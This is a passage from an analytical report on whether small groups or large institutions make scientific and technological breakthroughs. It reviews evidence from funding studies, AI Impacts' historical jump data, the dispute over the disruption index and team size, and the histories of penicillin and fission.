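| All of it | 1% | 6 months |
| One tenth | 9% | 4.6 years |
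| One hundredth | 50% | 25 years |
| One thousandth | 91% | 45 years |
| None | 100% | 50 years |

If the institutions put one hundredth of their effort into the idea, they would take about 50 years to find it alone, or about 25 with the group also looking. The group therefore satisfies the modest claim that outsiders find things the programmes would not soon have found. But the search fits within a working lifetime only because the idea is easy to find. If it needed thirty years of the whole field's effort, the group and the institutions together would take about 1,500 years, and the group's even chance of finding it first would have no practical value. Small groups should do best with ideas that are easy to find and that almost nobody is looking for, such as wheels on suitcases.

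The group also needs good judgement about which approach to pursue. Suppose there are a hundred plausible approaches, the group accounts for 1% of the total effort, and the institutions spread theirs evenly because nobody can tell which approach is right. If the group picks one approach at random, it has a 1% chance of being right and will then win about half the time, so its overall chance of making the discovery is 0.5%. Spreading its effort evenly would give it a 1% chance. Concentrating on one approach is better only if the group has more than about a 2% chance of picking correctly, twice that of a random choice. If it has a 20% chance of picking correctly, its chance of making the discovery is 10%, ten times its share of the effort.

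The right approach can be neglected without anyone obstructing it. AI Impacts observed that major advances tend to emerge while experts still disagree broadly about what will work. A sensible funder would then divide its money among many approaches, and if there were a hundred, the right one might get only a hundredth. If uncertainty alone caused the neglect, money should move quickly to the approach once it produces a good result, but if the Machiavelli effect caused it, the leaders of the field will keep resisting even then.

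### Giving researchers more freedom

Directly measuring how much effort goes into the right approach would require knowing which approach is right, so economists have instead studied the effects of funding rules. Most of this work covers American medical research, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder.

A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project that the researcher describes in advance. Renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich private foundation, chooses people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review if their early work has failed. If reviewers and short deadlines hold researchers back from good ideas, similar scientists should do better work under the foundation's rules.

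In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary funding. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the appointees. The institute's scientists published about 39% more articles than the comparison group, and 96% more articles in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into newer subjects, and published 35% more articles that did worse than the least cited of their own earlier work.

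The economists took the extra flops as a sign that the appointees were taking more risks, since a programme that merely picked rising stars should not produce more failures. This is plausible, but the flops rose roughly in line with total output, so an average article was about as likely to fail as before. The clearer change was in the share of articles that became major successes, which rose by about 40%.

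The foundation did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have seen promise that their publication records did not show. It also gave them more money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of freedom. Even so, this is good evidence that funding rules change what able researchers attempt. It does little to support the claim that small groups have an advantage, because the freedom came from a foundation with billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had similarly said that long-term government funding works.

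### What happens after a leader dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and used the similarity between articles to define the small subfields around each scientist's work. They compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

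After the leader of a subfield died, the leader's collaborators published much less in it. Scientists who had never worked with the leader published about 8.6% more than they otherwise would have, which made up for the collaborators' decline within about five years. These outsiders' extra articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Their success suggests that having nothing useful to add was not the only reason outsiders had stayed away.

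This is the best evidence for gatekeeping, but the gatekeeping differs from what Hall describes. Very few of the leaders were sitting on an NIH review panel or editing a journal when they died, so they could rarely block rivals personally. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. More in line with Hall's account, newcomers were slower to arrive where the subfield was close-knit, or where the leader's surviving collaborators had influence over grants and journals.

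The 1% group has an even chance only if institutions neglect the right approach a hundredfold. The rise of 8.6% after the leader's death suggests much milder neglect, but that figure is an average over many subfields, a few of which may have been almost closed. The outsiders were also not necessarily small groups. In this study, an outsider is anyone who had not written with the leader, so some could have had large laboratories and several grants.

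### Whether reviewers can recognise good work

If cliques had taken over peer review, reviewers' scores should be poor predictors of which projects will succeed. Li and Agha (2015) tested this in *Big Names or Big Ideas* by comparing the scores of more than 130,000 NIH research grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the articles, citations and patents that each grant produced.

Reviewers' scores predicted results. A grant scored one standard deviation worse than another, a typical gap between proposals, led on average to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited articles and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. These figures account for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, university and career stage, so reviewers were recognizing merit in the proposals themselves, not only rewarding famous names.

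This evidence favours the institutions, but it has a large gap. Li and Agha could follow only the proposals that NIH funded, so their study would miss any idea that reviewers had shut out. Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers, so a field that shares a mistaken view could score a proposal highly and then cite its results. The patents partly address this problem, because companies have less reason to care about academic fashion.

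The scores are less useful near the top. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores barely separated the more productive grants from the less productive ones. When money is short, many funding decisions fall in this range. Reviewers can apparently tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one, but their choices among strong proposals are partly luck. An unusual idea could easily lose to other strong proposals if it makes even one reviewer uneasy.

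### The outsiders nobody remembers

Stories about rejected geniuses make outsiders look more reliable than they are. Katalin Karikó spent years failing to win grants for her work on messenger RNA, and her university demoted her. Her research later made the main Covid-19 vaccines possible, and she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. People know about her because she was right, but few people write about the researchers whose grant applications failed in the same years and whose ideas would not have worked. Judging all outsiders by the ones who succeeded is an error called survivorship bias.

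Suppose reviewers reject a thousand unconventional proposals, of which ten would have worked. Historians will later find the ten mistakes but hardly any of the 990 correct rejections, so the reviewers will look foolish although they were right 99% of the time. An outsider who points out that experts also laughed at the Wright brothers has given no reason to think that a given rejected idea is one of the ten.

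If reviewers reject a thousand proposals from outsiders, and only ten would have succeeded, they might still have been wrong to reject them all. At $1 million per proposal, funding all of them would cost $1 billion, or $100 million for each success. That would be worth the money if one of the successes were a treatment that slowed ageing, but not if all ten were slightly better laboratory tests. A funder can therefore believe that nearly all outsiders are mistaken and still set aside money for them.

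Survivorship bias can also make institutions look better than they are. Karikó carried on after her demotion, but another researcher with an equally good idea might have given up. If nobody else ever has the idea, nobody will know that the reviewers made a mistake. The history of science therefore leaves out most of the bad ideas that reviewers stopped and some of the good ones, and nobody knows in what proportion.

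A funder could test whether its reviewers choose the right proposals by also funding a random sample of those they reject, then comparing the results of the two groups. Some funders already award grants by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done so for certain grants since 2013, but only among proposals that reviewers have first judged acceptable, so its lottery can't show whether reviewers rejected good ideas.

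## How often technology has jumped, and who made the jumps

Christiano expects sudden leaps to be rare wherever many people are trying to improve something. History allows a rough check, because successful inventions usually left records of their height, speed or range. AI Impacts gathered such records for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, to help judge whether progress in AI is likely to jump. The project measured each jump but did not sort the jumps by who made them.

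### Measuring a jump

The researchers measure a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the average past rate, minus the years since the last record (AI Impacts, 2019).

Superconductors make a simple example. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and a higher limit makes it easier to use. In 1911 the highest known limit was 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record stood at 35 K in 1986 and reached 93 K in 1987 with YBCO, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. The calculation is:

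- Past rate: (35 − 4.2) ÷ 75 years ≈ 0.41 K a year
- New improvement: 93 − 35 = 58 K
- Years of progress at the past rate: 58 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 141
- Minus the one year that passed: a jump of about 140 years

How many years ahead a jump was depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. AI Impacts treated this one as a straight line. Assuming instead that the temperature rose by a constant percentage each year, just under 3%, puts the same discovery only about 34 years ahead. The assumption matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that allows for their accelerating growth.

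A large jump, of a century or more, also counts as robust if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with an established trend. The printing press failed this second test. Book production in Western Europe rose sharply after its invention, but the data have only one point every fifty or hundred years, and production had risen almost as much in some earlier centuries.

### Ten events in twelve trends

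Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that produced a jump both large and robust. Some of them produced more than one. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, broke the height record on three slightly different definitions of the tallest structure. The project's totals therefore depend on what one counts:

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Large and robust jumps |
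|---|---|---|---|
| **Events** | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| **Jumps** | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| **Trends with at least one** | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of jumps, because measuring the same event in more ways adds jumps without adding events. The share of trends with jumps is the better guide to frequency, but overlapping measures affect it too. The twelve trends include three for the height of structures and two for the size of ships. When the trends are grouped by subject, nine of 21 subjects (43%) have large, robust jumps.

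Neither percentage applies to technology in general, because the researchers looked specifically for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering rewards, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts says its figures can serve at most as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even that bound is uncertain, because the researchers covered only short periods of some trends and may have missed jumps outside them.

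The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, although long stretches of ancient history with poor records lower that rate. These jumps still accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, while AI Impacts elsewhere describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare. Both can be right, since even in these hand-picked trends only 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps.

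A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. American deaths from syphilis were already falling quickly before penicillin, which caused no jump in that trend. The researchers also found no jump of ten years or more in either of their AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition.

The pattern gives Christiano some support. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The three measures closest to overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, had none. But value is hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed some jumps. They also did not test directly whether jumps become rarer as more people work on improving a measure.

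### A less selective sample

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) rated 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, including condoms, candles and roller coasters. He used the list to try to avoid favoring technologies that seemed to have jumped. He judged that 19 had probably jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

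Sempere's list is fairer than AI Impacts', but his ratings are weaker. He mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgement, and he acknowledged that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. Of the eight subjects both projects covered, Sempere rated seven as plausible big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three. That is close to his guess that one-third would hold up, though eight cases are too few to confirm it.

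A researcher on the AI Impacts project objected that some entries are very broad. "Robotics", for example, covers hundreds of technologies, and at least one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by separating the broad entries from the narrow ones and found big jumps in 24% of each group.

Another critic questioned what had actually jumped in some of these cases. Sempere counted petroleum because people began using far more of it from about 1850. But use of a new fuel soars when it replaces an old one, even if the cost of lighting a house falls only gradually. For the transistor, Sempere chose the type now used in microchips. It was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept improving at about the same rate when it appeared.

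The same critic pointed out that 24% is the chance of a big jump at *some* point in a technology's history. Transhumanists are usually interested in one moment, such as the arrival of the first assembler. A field could have a big jump early and then approach that moment in small steps, so the chance of a jump at that moment should be lower than 24%, unless something about the technology makes one likely there.

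One commenter on Sempere's survey rejected the search for smooth trends altogether, arguing that specialists can nearly always find a smooth graph afterwards, even when everyone else was surprised. European ships grew gradually over centuries, but they seemed sudden to people in Japan or Mexico who had never seen one. This is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but it doesn't help to identify who will build a technology.

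### Who made the ten jumps

The table below covers AI Impacts' ten large, robust events. The jump sizes come from AI Impacts, but the classifications by group and cause are this report's, and others could reasonably classify several of the events differently. "Investment" means the builders mainly spent more, or built something bigger, using existing methods.

| Event | Size of jump | Who achieved it | Rough size of the effort | Main cause |
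|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 years in height | The Egyptian crown | No surviving accounts; probably thousands of labourers | Both |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 years in ship size | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and a shipping company | Several years' work at a large shipyard | Investment |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years in speed of a short message | Cyrus Field's cable company | Private capital and ships from two navies | Investment |
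| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 years in speed of a short message | Field and newly formed companies | A cable about twice as heavy, laid by the *Great Eastern* | Investment |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 years in altitude | The German military and the arms maker Krupp | Part of a national war effort | Investment |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years in crossing speed | John Alcock and Arthur Brown | Two airmen and a small ground crew, in a bomber made by Vickers, a large arms company | Neither: gradual progress passed a threshold |
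| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 years in length of span | The Port of New York Authority and its engineer Othmar Ammann | Nearly $60 million | Both |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years in power per kilogram | The Manhattan Project | Over 100,000 people and about $23 billion in 2018 money | Both |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years in speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | The Soviet state | Thousands of people in design bureaus and factories | Investment |
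| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | 140 years in temperature | Research groups at two American universities | Nine scientists signed the paper | New idea |

Institutions made eight of the ten jumps. Public bodies made five of these and private companies made three. The superconductor is the only clear success for a small group. Alcock and Brown were a small team, but they flew a plane that a large company had developed for the war.

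The main cause was investment in five cases, a new idea in one, and both together in three. The bridge was one of the three. Ammann relied on a theory, still unconfirmed, that the weight of a long deck would help steady it. This let him build the deck far thinner for its length than usual, but the idea would have been no use without a public authority that could pay for the bridge.

With the atomic bomb, it is hard to separate the role of the idea from that of the money. Physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were possible from about 1939, shortly after the discovery of fission, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on building them. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the government may have spent so much because it could already see that a huge jump was possible. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount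 of material, so a small budget would not have bought a small bomb. If so, the idea both made the jump possible and attracted the money to achieve it.

The flight had a different kind of cause. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners six years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually for another sixteen years, and all the gains in speed entered the Atlantic record at once when an aeroplane could finally fly far enough. Alcock and Brown deserve credit for completing a dangerous crossing, but hundreds of engineers had produced the jump. The Soviet missile involved a similar threshold, because a missile that coasts most of the way can cross an ocean only if it is going extremely fast. Grace thinks somebody watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

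Counting institutions also leaves out the part individuals played. Field, a paper merchant, led all five attempts to lay the Atlantic cable between 1857 and 1866. He put in his own money, and when investors lost interest he raised more and formed new companies. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. As far as she can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because Brunel thought it was a good idea. Both men could choose their own direction, as a small group can, but they relied on large sums of other people's money.

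YBCO comes closest to what the small-group side predicts, although it fits the modest claim better than the strong one. Bednorz and Müller opened the way in 1986 with a related material, whose record was only 26 years ahead of the trend and not robust. The American groups found a much better member of the same family within months, but a Beijing laboratory independently reported a very similar compound within weeks of them, so others would soon have found YBCO anyway. If a small group supplied an idea that the field would otherwise have lacked for long, it was probably Bednorz and Müller, whose discovery is not among the ten. The record then rose by 5.7 K a year instead of 0.41 K, as many laboratories joined the search.

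A large jump can also have little practical use. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years as a passenger ship, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

### How far ten cases can go

The measures favour institutions because a record for the tallest building, the biggest ship or the longest bridge nearly always goes to somebody with a large workforce. Small groups may do better at finding a proof or a chemical process, but such discoveries seldom belong to a century-long numerical trend. Some of the ten events are also connected. Field backed both cables, the *Great Eastern* laid the second one, and four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic.

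Small groups do better in Sempere's list of twelve big jumps, sorted in the same rough way. They made four: the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Gutenberg's printing press, Marconi's radio, and the cheap production of aluminium, by a process that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886. Large institutions made five: nuclear weapons, spaceflight, radar, Ford's mass-produced cars, and the transistor used in microchips. Petroleum, rockets and the copying of DNA are too mixed to assign to either side. But popular histories often credit a single inventor, so this list may be as biased towards small groups as AI Impacts' list is towards institutions.

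Even if the ten events had been a random sample of all jumps, one small-group success in ten would be statistically compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 45%. The share of successes also means little without the share of attempts, and neither project counted failed attempts. One jump in ten would be five times small groups' share of serious attempts if they made 2% of them, but a fifth of their share if they made half.

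## What studies of team size show

Ten historical jumps are too few to show which kind of group makes more breakthroughs. Scientific papers offer a far larger sample, because nearly all list their authors and the earlier work they used. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, collected records of more than 65 million papers, American patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Other researchers doubt that their measure can support this conclusion, and the two sides were still arguing in October 2026.

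### The disruption index

The measure is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 to study patents. It depends on what later authors cite. If a paper makes earlier work unnecessary, people who use the paper should stop citing the work it built on. If the paper extends the earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

where

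- i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references
- j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

If 60 later works cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references, the paper's score is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 + 20 + 120) = 0.2. Scores run from −1, for a paper that is always cited together with its references, to 1, for a paper that has completely replaced them in later citations. The 120 works that cite only the references pull the score towards zero. If there were only 20 such works, the score would be 0.4.

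Wu, Wang and Evans illustrate the index with two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper introduced a model of "self-organised criticality" and started new lines of research. It scored 0.86, in the top 1%. A 1995 paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had described in the 1920s. Later authors nearly always cited it together with older work, and it scored −0.58, in the bottom 3%. The researchers also asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields, and the scores broadly matched their choices.

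### Scores for small and large teams

The average paper by a team of 50 ranked 70 percentiles lower for disruption than the average paper by a single author. The gap was 30 percentiles for patents and 50 for software. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. Large teams did better on citations, and ten-person teams were unusually likely to write a highly cited paper.

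Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same person to test whether the difference arises because small teams attract a different kind of scientist. They used records they had matched to about 38 million authors. A person's papers tended to score lower when the team was larger, even after the researchers accounted for the year and the broad field. They concluded that most of the difference comes from team size itself.

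That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A physicist might work out a speculative idea alone and join fifty colleagues to run an expensive experiment. The first paper could easily be more disruptive, but adding fifty people to that project would not necessarily have made it less so. The researchers found similar results when they used a finer measure of topic, but two papers on the same topic can still come from very different kinds of project.

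The evidence is weakest for computing. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern among papers. The database covered only journals, while researchers in those fields mostly publish at conferences. The software data don't fill this gap well. The researchers could place only 26,900 of the 16 million projects they collected in a citation network, and 69% of those had the maximum score of 1, so the index barely distinguished between them.

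Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to attract citations. Both patterns are what one would expect if small teams were working on neglected ideas. Because of the delay, a study that counts citations for only a few years may underrate their papers.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

Research teams have grown steadily since the 1950s. If large teams disrupt less, science as a whole may have become less disruptive too. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported such a decline in Nature in 2023. According to the University of Minnesota, they studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the five years after publication. Average disruption scores fell by around 90%, to values close to zero, according to *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman's (2026) commentary on the dispute that followed.

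Breakthroughs can continue even as the average disruptiveness of papers falls. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, includes one of 41 million papers in which the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about level for six decades. Their share shrank because researchers published far more papers of other kinds. For someone waiting for one great discovery, the number matters more than the share.

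Critics have offered several reasons to doubt that the average fell as much as the scores suggest. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, blame changes in citation habits. Scientists now publish more papers and cite more references in each, which lowers scores even if the science is no different. Suppose the invented paper had listed twenty more references. Ten of the 60 works that cited only the paper might also cite one of the added references, and another 100 works might cite the added references but not the paper. The score would then be (50 − 30) ÷ (50 + 30 + 220), or about 0.07, a third of what it was. Before publication, a referee for Nature had also been unsure whether scores from different decades could be compared, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

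Another criticism is that missing data inflated some scores. The Economist reported in August 2026 that Vincent Holst and colleagues at two Belgian universities had found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a perfect score of 1 in the original analysis. Most had this score because the database listed no references for them. If the database lost the invented paper's reference list, all 80 works that cite it would seem to cite it alone, and its score would rise from 0.2 to 1. The critics checked a random sample of these records, and 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references.

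Such errors can produce a large decline even if they affect few papers. Suppose every paper's true score were zero, and the database was missing the references of 10% of papers from 1950 but only 1% of those from 2010. The average score would fall 90%, from 0.10 to 0.01, even though science had not changed. Vincent Ginis, who led the Belgian research, said in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears once his team corrects the errors, but he did not claim that science is becoming more disruptive.

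The patent data that Park, Leahey and Funk used had a similar problem, because some citations were missing. After restoring missing citations, Macher and colleagues (2023) found in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* that the number of highly disruptive patents had increased since 1980, particularly in information technology.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied to the Belgian critics in Nature in August 2026. They reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model, and the decline remained. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That comparison may make the decline sound larger than it is, because Nobel-winning papers averaged only 0.10 in Wu, Wang and Evans' data. Park, Leahey and Funk also said that one in five works in the critics' sample was not research. These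 works included editorials, obituaries and even children's books, which often have no references to begin with.

The critics have replied again, and outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The original study relied partly on Web of Science, a commercial database whose records its authors were not allowed to share. Holst's team used a free alternative, and each side says the other mishandled the data.

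Evidence that doesn't depend on citations gives some support to the claim that disruption has declined. The inventory includes studies of patent texts, car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, all of which found falling disruption. But Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the inventory, and they found the studies mainly by looking for work that cited four papers, two of which Funk had co-written. The inventory's many citation studies also share databases, so a flaw in one database could affect dozens of results. The critics' random sample leaves little doubt that missing references inflated the early scores, but how much of the decline would remain in clean data is still uncertain.

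### Whether the small-team advantage is real

Long reference lists could also explain the result for team size, because larger teams usually cite more references. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), Petersen and colleagues accounted for the number of references and citations and found that the small-team advantage largely disappeared. In some of their analyses, larger teams scored slightly higher.

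In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu, who was also the lead author of the 2019 study, replied that this result came from counting citations for only five years. They reproduced Petersen and colleagues' result, but when they counted citations for ten years or more, small teams scored higher again. They saw the same reversal in a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 when they extended the count from five years to nearly twenty. This answers the earlier criticism well, and it fits the finding that small teams' papers take longer to attract attention.

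A newer criticism comes from Huang and Xie (2026). The original result was that smaller teams are more disruptive, and *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* reversed it in two ways, using about 47 million publications. Huang and Xie first randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. But deleting a reference to the work a paper built on makes the paper look more disruptive, and the largest teams lost the most references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that the deletions change more than the length of the list, and they treat the exercise as a check on the index rather than proof that larger teams cause disruption.

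They then built a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They also tested whether the index could pick out famous work. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new index and 73% of the time on the old one. For papers behind the journal Science's breakthroughs of the year, the figures were 95% on the new index and 26% on the old one, which is worse than chance.

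Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that identifying important papers is not the same as identifying disruptive ones. Their main example is the 1995 Bose–Einstein paper, which extended to sodium a result another group had achieved with rubidium atoms earlier that year. In their data, the paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. It scores −0.59 when compared with the rubidium paper alone, but close to +1 when compared with lesser-known papers on magnetic and optical traps, and the new index gives these comparisons equal weight.

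A heavily cited paper with many rarely cited references will nearly always look disruptive on the new index, regardless of its effect on the work it built on. This is because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. Suppose 100 later works cite a paper, and only 40 works have ever cited one of its references. Even if all 40 cite both, the comparison gives (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = +0.2.

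This is a serious flaw in the new index, but it doesn't show that the original finding was correct. Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references and found that teams were more likely than single authors to write strongly developmental papers. That supports the 2019 claim about developmental papers, but the comparison didn't cover disruptive ones. Teams could also be more likely to write those, if fewer of their papers fall in between. A small-team advantage in disruption is plausible but not yet established.

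### From papers to technologies

Even if the 2019 finding is right, it is about the number of names on a paper, which is a poor guide to the kind of organisation behind it. Bednorz and Müller count as a team of two, although they worked for IBM. A programme with thousands of staff can publish its results in hundreds of papers by three or four people each.

The studies also measure size on a smaller scale than the dispute about institutions does. Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the articles in the 2019 study. A team of ten is large by that standard but could still count as a small group in the dispute. Most of the data therefore compare small teams with slightly larger ones, and contain little about groups of a dozen competing with companies of ten thousand.

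Funding seems to matter separately from team size. Wu, Wang and Evans examined about 478,000 papers from 2004 to 2014 that had acknowledged support from one of five large government funders. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write cautious proposals to suit them, or that a funded team may feel bound to its original plan. Any of these explanations would fit the view that freedom to choose a direction matters more than size. But the agencies may have chosen to fund work that was already developmental, so the comparison can't show that the grants changed what the teams did.

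A similar problem affects evidence about companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues studied 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to industry went on to publish less disruptive work. Company researchers may have fewer new ideas, or their employers may keep the best ones secret. Published papers can't show which is true, but secrecy is quite likely for a technology as valuable as AGI.

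A paper can also score low when it reports the kind of success transhumanists are waiting for, the first working version of something long predicted. The index is therefore better suited to studying who finds new ideas than who makes them work. Physicists first made Bose-Einstein condensates seventy years after they were predicted, and later papers still cited Bose and Einstein. The first assembler would probably have a similar history. Drexler described assemblers in the 1980s, so later papers might cite his books along with the paper announcing a working one, and that paper could score as developmental.

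Even for ideas, averages are a weak guide to the rarest cases. The most disruptive 5% of papers in the 2019 study numbered about 1.2 million. A group that writes more than its share of those may not write more than its share of the few that could start a new technology.

Nobel-winning papers are a closer match for breakthroughs, but researchers disagree about them too. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small, disruptive teams wrote a disproportionately large share of these papers. Huang and Xie found that prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. A few giant collaborations can distort such an average. In Huang and Xie's set of 468 eligible Nobel papers, a single paper with a thousand authors would raise the average by about two.

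Not all prize-winning discoveries are disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu scored 511 Nobel papers on the original index, and 107 of them, about a fifth, had negative scores. Nobel papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to be highly disruptive, but also three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental.

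## From small discovery to large programme

Many famous technologies needed both a few people with an idea and a large programme to develop it, so either side can claim them, depending on which stage they call the breakthrough. Penicillin and nuclear fission are well-documented examples, and a recent one is the transformer, the network design behind large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained first to predict text.

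### Penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, noticed that bacteria were not growing near a mould on one of his dishes. He and two assistants tried to extract the active substance, but it was too unstable. According to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, he decided that nobody could turn it into a usable drug and moved on. But he published his findings and sent samples of the mould to other laboratories, including one at Oxford.

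Almost nobody followed this up for a decade. Then Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's papers, and he and his head of department, Howard Florey, decided to study the mould. Britain's Medical Research Council could spare them only £25, but the Rockefeller Foundation in New York gave them £1,500 for a year. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract the drug in a stable form, and six women grew the mould in bedpans and later in 500 specially made pots. In spring 1940 penicillin protected infected mice. Early in 1941 the group gave it to a policeman who was dying of an infection. He improved at first, but died after the supply ran out.

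British companies were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States. At a government farm-research laboratory in Illinois, Andrew Moyer increased the yield tenfold by adding a waste product of starch-making to the liquid the mould grew in. His colleagues found a more productive strain on a melon from a local market. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* reports that the government considered more than 175 companies for mass production and chose 21. American output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

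The American programme succeeded even though its scientific leaders preferred a different approach. In *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, Sampat (2022) explains that the government's Committee on Medical Research thought chemical synthesis was a surer route than growing mould. It funded nine companies, two universities and a government laboratory to attempt synthesis, but none succeeded during the war. The committee also helped the companies growing mould, mainly by persuading them to take part and passing information between them. The four leading companies paid for their own research.

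Penicillin would probably have become available without the Americans, but later and in much smaller amounts. In 1944 the United States made forty times as much as Britain, whose factories mostly copied Oxford's methods. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how a yeast company in the occupied Netherlands also made the drug secretly. Its scientists began in 1943 with only Fleming's 1929 paper and found a different mould that worked. A Swiss journal article about the Allied research helped them in 1944, and the company was selling penicillin by January 1946.

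### Nuclear fission

The physicist Enrico Fermi began bombarding elements with neutrons in Rome in 1934. He split uranium atoms without realising it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken in two and released a large amount of energy. Four people had made and explained the discovery with ordinary laboratory equipment.

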